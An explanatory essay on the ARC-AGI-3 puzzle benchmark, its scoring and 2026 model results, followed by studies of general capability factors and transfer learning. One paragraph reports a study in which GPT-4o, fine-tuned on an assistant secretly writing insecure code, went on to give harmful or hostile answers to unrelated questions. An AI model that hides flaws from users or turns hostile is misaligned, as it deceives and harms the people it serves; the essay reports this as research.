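The third test, released in March 2026, has 135 games: 25 public ones and two hidden sets of 55. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nothing moves until the player acts. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and how to reach it. The designers left out numbers, letters and recognisable things such as keys or flowers, and they made the hidden games differ in kind from the public ones.

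In one game, cd82, the screen shows a container and, in the top left corner, a small pattern. By pressing keys, the player discovers that one turns the container and another makes it dip into paint and pour. The player also has to guess that the pattern is a target and that the container's direction determines where the paint goes. The solution is to turn the container the right way before each dip, until the paint matches the pattern. Later levels in each game combine what the player has learned with something new.

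ARC Prize scores a player by the number of actions it takes. The score for each completed level is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline, the median number among people who completed that level on their first try. (With an even number of people, h is the higher of the two middle values.) An unfinished level scores zero. If people needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, it scores 25 per cent. If it needed 100, it would score 1 per cent, though in practice ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline to save money. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from making up for bad play elsewhere. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a system for playing these games, gives a slightly different version of the official formula, with the limit applied after squaring, but the two agree whenever the AI takes at least as many actions as people.

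Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on, which adds up to 15. Suppose a model matches people on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the next two, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15 per cent,

although it completed three levels out of five. The total score is the average over all the games, so low totals make models look worse than a simple count of completed levels would. For the same reason, part of a sudden rise in the total can come from models finishing levels faster that they could already finish.

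### Below 1 per cent

At the launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. Completing just the first level of every game at human speed would have earned several per cent, so the models were failing almost completely.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games by the two models, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent, and identifies three common kinds of failure.

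The most frequent failure was identifying an action's effect but not its purpose. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the pattern.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the bat-and-ball game Breakout, and wasted its moves testing that idea. These models drew comparisons that didn't apply, whereas people in the radiation experiments overlooked a story that would have helped them.

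Finally, a model could finish a level without understanding it. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The game was about matching shapes and pushing them, but the first level could be completed despite this mistake. On the second level, Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The researchers used AI coding tools to search the recordings, then checked the findings by hand. They had to get GPT-5.5's reasoning from a separate run in a different test mode, so its explanations may not match what happened in the scored games. Still, the failures look much like those sceptics describe, particularly the third, in which the model completed one level but learned nothing it could use on the next.

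### How much the models could remember

Some of this failure may have come from models losing their earlier reasoning. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model receives and keeps from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's original harness, OpenAI's models kept their visible replies from turn to turn but lost their hidden reasoning after every action, so they had a record of what they had written but not of why they had written it.

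In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time, with two settings enabled. One kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves. The other, called compaction, summarised the older part of a long game instead of cutting it off. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of the game cd82, where no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's overall score with these settings as 38.3 per cent. OpenAI measured that score itself, and the official score was 7.8 per cent.

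Chollet replied that anything built for the test, or containing knowledge of its format, was not allowed, but general settings available to every customer were fair. Before the launch, for example, researchers at Duke University had written a harness after studying a few of the public games. On a version of one game, Opus 4.6 scored zero without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it, but on another game it scored zero either way. Much of the intelligence in the first game had come from the researchers, which is a good reason for the rule. Memory is different, because it contains no hints about how to win and people in the test had it too.

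### From 1.5 to 62.7 per cent

Official scores on one of the hidden sets rose quickly during 2026.

| Model | Official score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |

The scores are not perfectly comparable, because ARC Prize reworded the instructions when it tested Opus 4.8 to encourage models to carry notes forward. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that retesting the earlier models would have cost too much. The rewording probably explains at most a small part of the rise, because most of the rise came after it.

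Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, was the first model to do well on a substantial part of the test. ARC Prize attributed this to better logical reasoning, and noted that the model translated games into algebra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility that Anthropic trained the model on similar games, since it developed Opus 5 after the format had become public. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

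Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found some support for this. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 on Witness, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one fairly conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of a particular type. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one bad result could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Both readings are reasonable, and two private games are too few to choose between them. But the smaller overall gain on Witness suggests that Opus 5's general improvement was smaller than its gain on ARC-AGI-3.

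### GPT-6 Astra

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main scores because the foundation was using two harnesses by then.

- The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model sees everything it needs to solve the game but has to decide what to write in the notes it carries forward. Astra scored 62.7 per cent.
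- The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use the memory features that its developer built for general use. For Astra these were the two that OpenAI had tried in July, retained reasoning and compaction. Astra scored 99.9 per cent.

Memory seems to have mattered more than long reasoning. Users can set how much a model reasons before it answers. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with that setting at "none". In the Standard harness, it scored 35.2 per cent at "none" and 17.5 per cent at "low". This may be because Astra, without hidden reasoning, put more of its working into the notes, which it could still read on the next move.

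The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. The adapter score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers kept their memories between moves. Human memory is itself a product of evolution, and there is no obvious reason to discount a machine's memory because engineers helped organise it, although a strict sceptic could object that people manage their own memories without an engineer's help.

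With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, where it scored 98.6 per cent, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels. On average it used 51.7 per cent fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep using more actions than people even after they could complete the games, because it thought they would need more exploration. That was wrong for Astra. ARC Prize now finds that leading models either fail to understand a game or understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person.

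### How far the result goes

Sutskever said in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. That is no longer true of the best model on one narrow measure, which is how much play it needs, once trained, to learn a new game of this kind. Amodei had argued that human learning on the job should be compared with a model's learning within its current input. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing that kind of learning, and Astra passed it.

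The denominator in Chollet's definition also includes everything the learner knew beforehand. The action count starts at the first move of the game, so it leaves out Astra's training and what the testers learned in childhood. Language models need far more text than children do, and these scores don't show that this has changed. Limiting the games to very basic knowledge, which was meant to make prior training irrelevant, can only make specific facts irrelevant. A model may also have learned general habits in training, such as testing one key at a time, that help with almost any puzzle.

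The action count also leaves out thinking. A model can consider hundreds of possible moves before making one, and only that move is counted. People can think before they act too, but the testers had little reason to save actions. ARC Prize paid them a $5 bonus for each game they completed, however many actions they used, and asked them to finish within about 20 minutes. Pressing a key is often the quickest way for a person to find out what it does. The testers could perhaps have used fewer actions if the bonus had depended on it, so Astra's lead in efficiency is less certain than its completion of nearly everything.

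Cost is a weaker objection. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the bonus, so the model was roughly 20 times as expensive as a person who succeeded. That would matter to an employer today, but prices for a given level of ability have been falling fast. By the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring above 90 per cent on both earlier tests, at a cost per task that Alberto calls negligible in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

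The possibility that Astra was trained on similar games is harder to dismiss. OpenAI also had months in which it could have prepared Astra for the format, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. ARC Prize kept the test games hidden and made them differ from the public ones, so memorised solutions would not have helped. A developer could still generate thousands of its own games with unstated rules and train a model to explore them. The model would then have learned a real and fairly general skill, working out small puzzle games, but its score would be weak evidence of how well it could learn a new office job. Ning expects developers to broaden their training in this way as new tests appear, as happened earlier with programming.

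Like chess and Go, the games are also much tidier than most work. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, nothing changes while the player thinks, and every game has a definite way to win. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. At the launch, it warned that a perfect score would not prove artificial general intelligence (AGI). In September, it described Astra as a step change in ability but again cautioned that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

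ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI systems can improve themselves. At the March launch, it planned yearly releases up to a fifth version, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). Each version targets what current models do badly, so a low first score on the next one would be unsurprising, and how long the score stays low will be more informative. Models took about five years to pass 85 per cent on the first test, at most 16 months on the second, and less than six months on the third with the adapter. Part of that acceleration comes from the attention and money the tests now attract, but it still leaves little support for the idea that learning unfamiliar puzzles was a fixed barrier.

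## Does competence in one area carry over to others?

GPT-6 Astra learned nearly all the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, but that doesn't show whether the training that prepared it for such games also made it better at, say, bookkeeping. Models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others. These correlations are very high, but they could arise even if training in one area didn't improve performance in another. Researchers have also run experiments in which they teach a model one thing and test it on another. They find that learning does transfer, mostly between related skills or into subjects the model already partly knows.

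### How researchers find a general factor

Suppose researchers have the scores of many models on K different tests. They put the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models, which is called the first component. If all its weights are positive, a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all the tests, so researchers treat it as a general factor. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation.

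If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, and r is not negative, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

With ten tests, the share is 10 per cent if the tests are unrelated (r = 0), 55 per cent if r is 0.5, and 91 per cent if r is 0.9.

In people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in 591 language models. Across 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning, the average correlation was 0.73, and the general factor, estimated with a related method, accounted for 66 per cent of the variation.

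The figure is higher for models partly because they can answer thousands of questions without tiring, which makes their scores more reliable. People take shorter tests, in which chance errors hide some of the correlation. On the six shortest tests, the models' average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also rather alike. Nine of the 12 scores came from parts of one large exam, and none measured spatial ability, which full intelligence tests for people include. Ilić and Gignac therefore avoided calling their factor general intelligence, and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only learned knowledge.

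Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 models that had been through pre-training only. The first component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together for about 97 per cent. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Within each family of models, which share a training recipe but differ in size, the first component followed

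general capability ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

where C is the computing power used in training, θ is how efficiently the family turns computing power into capability, and ν is a constant for the family. The fit was close, with this formula accounting for over 90 per cent of the variation within a family.

This is useful for prediction. Ruan and colleagues used simple tests of models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do at more complicated tasks, such as operating software over several steps. But a factor that rises so regularly with computing power may mostly measure how much training each model received.

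Later studies also found a strong general factor, including *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers the most recent large set of models. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used tests created since 2023 and found a weaker general factor.

| Study | What it analysed | Share of the main factor |
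|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 8 tests | nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | models with at least 8 scores | about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% |

The percentages depend on the choice of models and tests, so differences between the percentages mean little. A set of models that ranges from very weak to very strong will produce high correlations on almost any tests.

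### Ten unrelated skills

Imagine a developer that wants its models to be good at ten skills, none of which helps with any other. It gives each model a larger budget than the last and always divides the budget equally among the skills. Suppose that every tenfold increase in spending on a skill adds 20 points to the model's score on it.

| Total budget | Spending on each skill | Score on each of the ten tests |
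|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 million | 20 |
| $100 million | $10 million | 40 |
| $1 billion | $100 million | 60 |

All ten scores rise together. The correlation between any two tests is exactly 1, and the first principal component accounts for all of the variation. Yet no skill carried over to another, because each improved only through the money spent on it.

Real scores are noisier, but that makes little difference. If luck independently moved each score up or down by about 5 points, the correlation between any two tests would still be about 0.91 across many models with these budgets. The first component would account for 92 per cent of the variation, slightly more than in any row of the table of real studies.

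To detect transfer, a developer would have to change the spending on one skill alone. Suppose the developer of the $100 million model spent an extra $90 million on the first skill, raising its score from 40 to 60. Without transfer, the other nine skills would stay at 40. If they also rose, the first skill would be helping them. Correlations across finished models can't show this, because developers usually improve many things at once.

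*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tries to correct for part of this problem by removing the overall improvement in scores over time, which lowers the main factor's share from 90 to 77 per cent. But two models released in the same month may have had very different budgets, so differences in budget could still explain what remains.

The same paper removes the main factor itself and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. It interprets this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one. Arithmetic alone would produce almost the same number. The main factor is close to a plain average of the five tests. Once that average is subtracted, a model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so positive scores on some tests require negative scores on others. With five tests, this makes the average correlation about −1/4.

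The pairs that stayed positively correlated are better evidence, since they go against this effect. Competition mathematics still correlated with hard science questions, and simple arithmetic problems with writing short programs. So some skills probably do group together, though 19 models are too few to be sure.

### One ability or many

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor, which would produce almost the same test scores. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

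Epoch AI saw its second component as a small reason to favour the contingent world. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and completing multi-step office tasks, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and related work but had not invested similarly in advanced mathematics, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

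The component was only borderline significant. Epoch AI also estimated many missing scores from those of similar models, which could have distorted the pattern. Its analysis covers models up to late 2025, so it doesn't describe today's Claude models either.

Another comparison by Epoch AI seems to favour the deep world. The median correlation was 0.79 between tests from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between tests from different categories. If skills were separate, one might expect a much larger gap. But growing budgets would also narrow the gap, and Epoch AI notes that tests covering models from many years will correlate highly for this reason.

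### The jagged profile

The general factor describes only the abilities that the tests measure. *A Definition of AGI* covers a wider range, and its results are much less even. Hendrycks and colleagues divide human mental ability into ten areas, based on more than a century of research with intelligence tests, and make each area worth 10 points.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
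| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Between these two models, mathematics and reasoning improved a lot while three areas didn't improve at all. A single ability that raised performance in every area would not have produced this pattern. The score for storing memories is zero because a model's parameters stay fixed after training, and making the model better at mathematics doesn't change that. The correlation studies could not have detected this weakness, because all their test questions can be answered without remembering anything from an earlier session.

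The total of 57 therefore needs careful interpretation. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to giving every area the same weight. A system that scored 90 per cent on speed and zero on storing memories would get nine points for speed, although a system that cannot retain new information is probably not generally intelligent. An average that multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, because each scored zero in at least one area.

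In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for these two models, so the profile is more than a year out of date. Newer models are still jagged, and even top models can struggle with skills that a child capable of Olympiad mathematics would learn quickly. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reports that a Google model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while a top model could read a clock with hands only 50.1 per cent of the time.

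### From English to Python

In a good transfer experiment, two copies of a model have the same training except for the skill whose effect the researchers want to measure. An early example is *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), by Danny Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained some small language models on Python code from scratch, and others on English text first and then on Python. By comparing the two, they worked out how much extra Python the English had been worth:

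D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the number of additional characters of Python that a model trained from scratch would have needed to do equally well. D_F is the number of characters of Python that the pre-trained model received, and N is its number of parameters. For transfer from English, the fitted constants were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula puts the benefit of pre-training on English at about 140 million characters of Python, nearly 500 times what the model was given. With ten times as much Python, the benefit rises only to about 215 million characters, or 72 times what the model was given. Pre-training therefore helps most when examples of the new task are scarce. A tenfold increase in model size multiplies the benefit by 2.4, so larger models benefited more from what they had already learned.

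Models that had seen a mixture of English and other programming languages gained more. For the same model size and 300,000 characters, the fitted formula gives about 550 million characters. These results fit well with Thorndike and Woodworth's idea from 1901 that practice carries over where tasks have elements in common. Other programming languages have more in common with Python than English does, but English also shares more with Python than it seems to, since programmers write comments in English and choose English words as names.

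The experiment measured how well the models predicted Python, not whether they could write working programs. When there was plenty of Python to train on, pre-training could make small models worse at this than training from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, because the earlier training seemed to make the models harder to change.

### Does learning to code improve other reasoning?

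Many AI researchers came to believe that training on computer code makes language models better at reasoning in general, because code is full of explicit, logical steps. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, tested this by training models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch, with and without code. Compared with training on text alone, the best mixtures of text and code raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by 8.2 per cent and on knowledge of the world by 4.2 per cent. These are relative gains, so a reasoning score of 50 would become about 54. Training on code improved coding itself far more, making scores 12 times as high.

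Adding code to the training data can also mean leaving out text, which might itself do harm. Jackson Petty and colleagues separated the two effects in the same year by training one set of models with code in place of some of the text, and another with code added to a fixed amount of text. More code helped with mathematics and with tasks that required structured output, such as turning a sentence into a logical formula. But it could make models worse at tasks that depend on grammar or on knowledge of the world.

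Najoung Kim and colleagues tested a narrower ability, keeping track of where things are as people in a story move them. If the book is in box A and somebody moves the contents of box A to box B, the model has to say where the book is. Models trained further on large amounts of code did this better than the same models before that training. Further training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit, so more training alone doesn't explain the gain. Code may have helped because following it also requires keeping track of what each variable contains.

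### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 publicly available models trained to reason. Most of those that did well at mathematics had failed to carry their gains over to other areas. The models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment.

They started with one model, Qwen3-14B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and gave it further training only on mathematics problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means that it imitated worked solutions written by a larger model. The other learned by RL, which rewarded its own correct solutions. To measure transfer, the researchers used the ratio

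(percentage gain on other tasks / percentage gain in mathematics) × 100.

If a model's mathematics scores rose by 20 per cent and its scores on other tasks by 5 per cent, the result would be 25, because the second gain is 25 per cent of the first. A negative result would mean that learning mathematics had made the model worse at other tasks.

Both copies improved at mathematics. The RL copy also improved on other kinds of reasoning, such as science and coding, and kept its ability to hold a conversation and follow instructions. The copy that learned by imitation lost some of its general abilities. It had changed much more internally, and its choice of words had shifted even on subjects unrelated to mathematics.

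Tianzhe Chu and colleagues found a similar contrast in 2025 when they changed a task's rules after training. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another task, the model practised following directions through city streets using compass points, then had to use left and right.

| Task with changed rules | Before further training | After RL | After imitation |
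|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Street directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

Training by imitation almost destroyed an ability the model already had. Reinforcement learning improved it, though by only 3.5 percentage points in the card game, and both tests were similar to the tasks the model had trained on.

A model may forget less when trained by RL because it stays fairly close to how it already behaves, rather than because it is trained on rewards. In RL it learns from its own attempts, while imitation pulls it towards somebody else's solutions. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in 2025 and found that how much a model forgot depended on how far training had moved its answers from the original ones.

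### New skill or old knowledge

RL might teach a model something new that is useful in many subjects, or it might get the model to use what it learned in pre-training more reliably. Rulin Shao and colleagues found an example of the second effect in 2025, when they trained a mathematical version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with rewards given at random. Its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when the rewards were correct. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, but they seem to have strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning in something like computer code, which happened to work well. Random rewards mostly failed to improve models from other developers.

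Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues, also in 2025, used RL to train models in six areas: mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables. The models improved easily in mathematics, coding and science, which are common in pre-training data, when they practised in other areas. They improved substantially in the other three only when they practised them directly.

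Together these results suggest that RL in one area can teach general habits, such as working through a problem carefully and checking the answer. These habits seem to help wherever the model already has relevant knowledge, but they can't make up for knowledge it lacks. This would explain why training on mathematics can improve science scores without making a model good at an unfamiliar job.

Other habits can spread even more widely. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time to a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code. This didn't happen with a model trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a class. The first model apparently learned something about what sort of assistant it was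 supposed to be. This is clear evidence that narrow training can have broad effects, but the change was in behaviour, not competence.

### Robots with different bodies

A person who can pick up a cup by hand can do it with tongs after a little practice. Robots have traditionally had to learn from data collected on their own hardware. In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project, a collaboration between Google and more than 20 other institutions, combined over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot and trained a single model on a large part of them.

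The most informative test tried a Google robot arm on skills that were missing from its own data but present in recordings of a smaller, cheaper arm. A model trained without data from other robots succeeded 27.3 per cent of the time, and a model trained on the combined data succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers retrained the second model without the smaller arm's recordings, its success rate fell to 42.8 per cent, so most of the gain came from those recordings.

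The combined data gave no such advantage when the robot faced unfamiliar objects and surroundings. It succeeded 62 per cent of the time without the extra data and 61 per cent with it. The model had transferred particular skills from one robot body to another, but had not become better at handling new things in general.

In 2025, Simar Kareer and colleagues tried to teach robots from videos of people. The videos helped little when the robot model had been pre-trained on a narrow set of data, but when it had been pre-trained on many scenes, tasks and types of robot, they nearly doubled its performance in situations that appeared only in the videos. This is some of the best evidence that breadth of training data can itself produce transfer.

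### Reusing a method

AlphaZero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, used separate networks for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. MuZero, another successor, also used a separate network for each game. The researchers reused their method from game to game, but the systems transferred no skill between games. They are therefore not proof that AI systems carry skill from one area to another, although they are sometimes cited as such.

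Developers who reuse a training method in a new area still need training tasks and a way of scoring answers there, but they can skip some of that work if skill transfers from other areas. A company that improves its model at law, medicine and engineering by setting up separate RL tasks for each may be reusing a method three times, even though one network learns all three skills. Users would see the model improve in all three areas and might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that progress in one had caused progress in the others.

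### The two students and the case for broad training

Sutskever illustrates poor transfer by comparing two students, one with 10,000 hours of competitive programming practice and one with 100. He argues that the first student's extra practice improves contest results without producing a better programmer. He told Patel that AI developers make this problem worse in their models by training them on every contest problem they can find, plus generated variations.

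He offered two explanations for the difference between models' test scores and their usefulness. One, which he called more whimsical, was that RL makes models too single-minded. The experiments by Huan, Chu and their colleagues don't support this as a general rule, since RL preserved other abilities better than imitation did. His other explanation was that developers choose RL tasks with the tests in mind, and that models generalise too poorly for this training to help with other tasks.

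In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new problems to match GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic questions. Several families of smaller models scored noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had learned the old test too specifically. The leading models did about equally well on both, so they had learned to solve arithmetic problems of that kind, but this doesn't show that training aimed at a test helps with different work. Claude Opus 5 gained less on Ning's private games than on ARC-AGI-3, which also partly fits Sutskever's suspicion.

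Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever replied that this student has "it", and said he had known someone like that at university. Patel suggested that pre-training might be like getting the 10,000 hours without having to put them in, since so much relevant material is already in the data. If so, pre-training succeeds through broad coverage rather than especially good generalisation. The RL results on different subjects fit this suggestion, because transfer was easiest into areas that pre-training covered well.

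Practice at one skill doesn't help people much with unrelated skills either, as the experiments on chess and memory training found. So the second student probably has an advantage because they learn every new thing quickly, not because 100 hours of contests taught them something useful about all programming. A model could match people on tests of transfer and still lack this ability to learn quickly.

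Amodei expects broader training to solve the problem. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, he told Patel he still believes, as he wrote in 2017, that clever new techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients. These include computing power, the amount and breadth of data, the length of training, and a training objective that still works at larger scale. He said that RL results now improve steadily with more training on a wide variety of tasks, as pre-training results did. RL started with mathematics contests, moved on to coding and is now spreading to many other tasks, so he expects it to generalise as pre-training did once GPT-2 learned from a broader range of text than GPT-1.

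GPT-2 had about 13 times as many parameters as GPT-1 and much more training data, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google ran a better test in 2021. They took a pre-trained model with 137 billion parameters and trained it to follow instructions on groups of language tasks, leaving out every task of the type they planned to test. For example, to test whether the model could judge if one sentence follows from another, they left all such tasks out of the instruction training. Performance on the omitted types generally rose as they added more groups of other tasks. With models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, the same training made performance on those types worse.

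This supports Amodei on an important point, that training on more kinds of task can improve a large enough model at kinds it hasn't practised. The robot experiments with human videos also support this. But a pre-trained model might already have partly known how to do each of the language tasks, and the training mostly taught it to follow instructions. The six-area RL experiment shows the limit more clearly, since practice in familiar subjects did little to improve performance in unfamiliar ones.

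RL works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. Patel thought Amodei's emphasis on such tasks suggested a lack of confidence in generalisation, because people learn to do work well whether or not it can be clearly scored. Amodei answered that models already generalise substantially from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't, which is why he was almost sure the approach would work. He had a little doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. In the worst case he described, models would master every task that can be checked and many, but not all, of those that can't.

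Huan's experiment gives this a little independent support, since practice on problems with checkable answers did not damage other abilities and sometimes improved them. That falls far short of showing that such practice would teach a model to write a good novel. The published experiments used models far smaller than the ones Amodei was describing. Both Hernandez and Wei found that transfer increases with size, so the results may understate what the largest models can do. A developer could test the argument directly by leaving a whole profession, such as law, out of a large model's RL training and measuring how much the model improved at it anyway. Law would still be in the pre-training data, so the developer would also need to try a kind of work that people have rarely written about.

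## Could AI reach human level without generalising as people do?

Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a chess master's intuition, so a machine can sometimes match people without the ability they rely on. The argument for longer timelines assumes that most human work, unlike chess, can't be done without the abilities people use for it. That assumption could fail in at least three ways. Developers might train models on so many kinds of work that few tasks would be unfamiliar to them. Models might use long inputs and written notes instead of learning on the job as people do. Models that generalise poorly might still be good enough at AI research to discover a better way of learning.

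### Sharing what one model learns

Each person has to learn a job separately, but a developer can train a model once and run as many copies as customers want. Suppose a job takes a person 1,000 hours to learn, and a model needs 1,000 times as much experience, or a million hours. If 100,000 copies then do the job, that experience comes to 10 hours per copy, a hundredth of what each person would need.

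But copies of a model can't learn everything they need from each other. A new bookkeeper has to find out which clients pay late, where the old invoices are and what the boss means by "urgent", and none of this helps a bookkeeper at another firm. If a person needs 100 hours to learn these things, a model that needs 1,000 times as much experience would need 100,000 hours in each job, or 50 years of full-time work. Extra computing power wouldn't shorten this, because the clients would still pay only once a month.

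The experience needed for each post is

r × (S / N + L)

where S is the number of hours a person takes to learn the part of the job that copies can share, L is the number for the local part, N is the number of copies, and r is how many times as much experience the model needs. With the figures above, a single hour of local learning would use up the whole advantage of copying.

But r could be lower for the local part, because a model already knows a great deal by the time it reaches a workplace. If it needed ten times as much local experience as a person instead of 1,000 times, it would need 1,000 hours for the local part and 10 for its share of the rest. That total of 1,010 hours is slightly less than the person's 1,100. So training need not be as efficient as human learning if the trained model can learn the details of a workplace about a tenth as efficiently as a person. GPT-6 Astra already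 does better than that on the small, tidy games of ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize found that it needed fewer actions than people.

Developers also have to turn the shared part of each job into training tasks. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 interview with the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Patel doubted that this is always possible. A programming exercise can run on an isolated computer with automatic scoring, but running a profitable business or negotiating a trade deal takes months, depends on other people, and can't be repeated thousands of times.

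Greenblatt replied that the tasks developers use for training already look very different from the work people give the finished models, and that transfer closes most of the gap. If he is right, developers only have to train models on tasks similar to each job. The RL experiments suggest that this will work better for law, which is well represented in pre-training text, than for work that people have rarely written about.

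### Notes and long inputs

In their February 2026 interview, Patel raised the problem of local learning with Amodei, using his own video editors as an example. Over several months, an editor learns Patel's tastes, the audience's preferences and how to trade one off against the other. Patel had tried giving language models simpler jobs, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, and rated their work about seven out of ten. He complained that he couldn't help them improve as he could an employee.

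Amodei thought a sufficiently capable model could get the same knowledge by reading. It could study the old interviews, the edit history and viewers' comments, and ask Patel's staff about anything unclear. He described in-context learning as a weaker and shorter-lived version of how people learn on the job. He said that it and broad training together "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He wasn't certain, but he expected the two to provide most of what was needed. He also said that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two.

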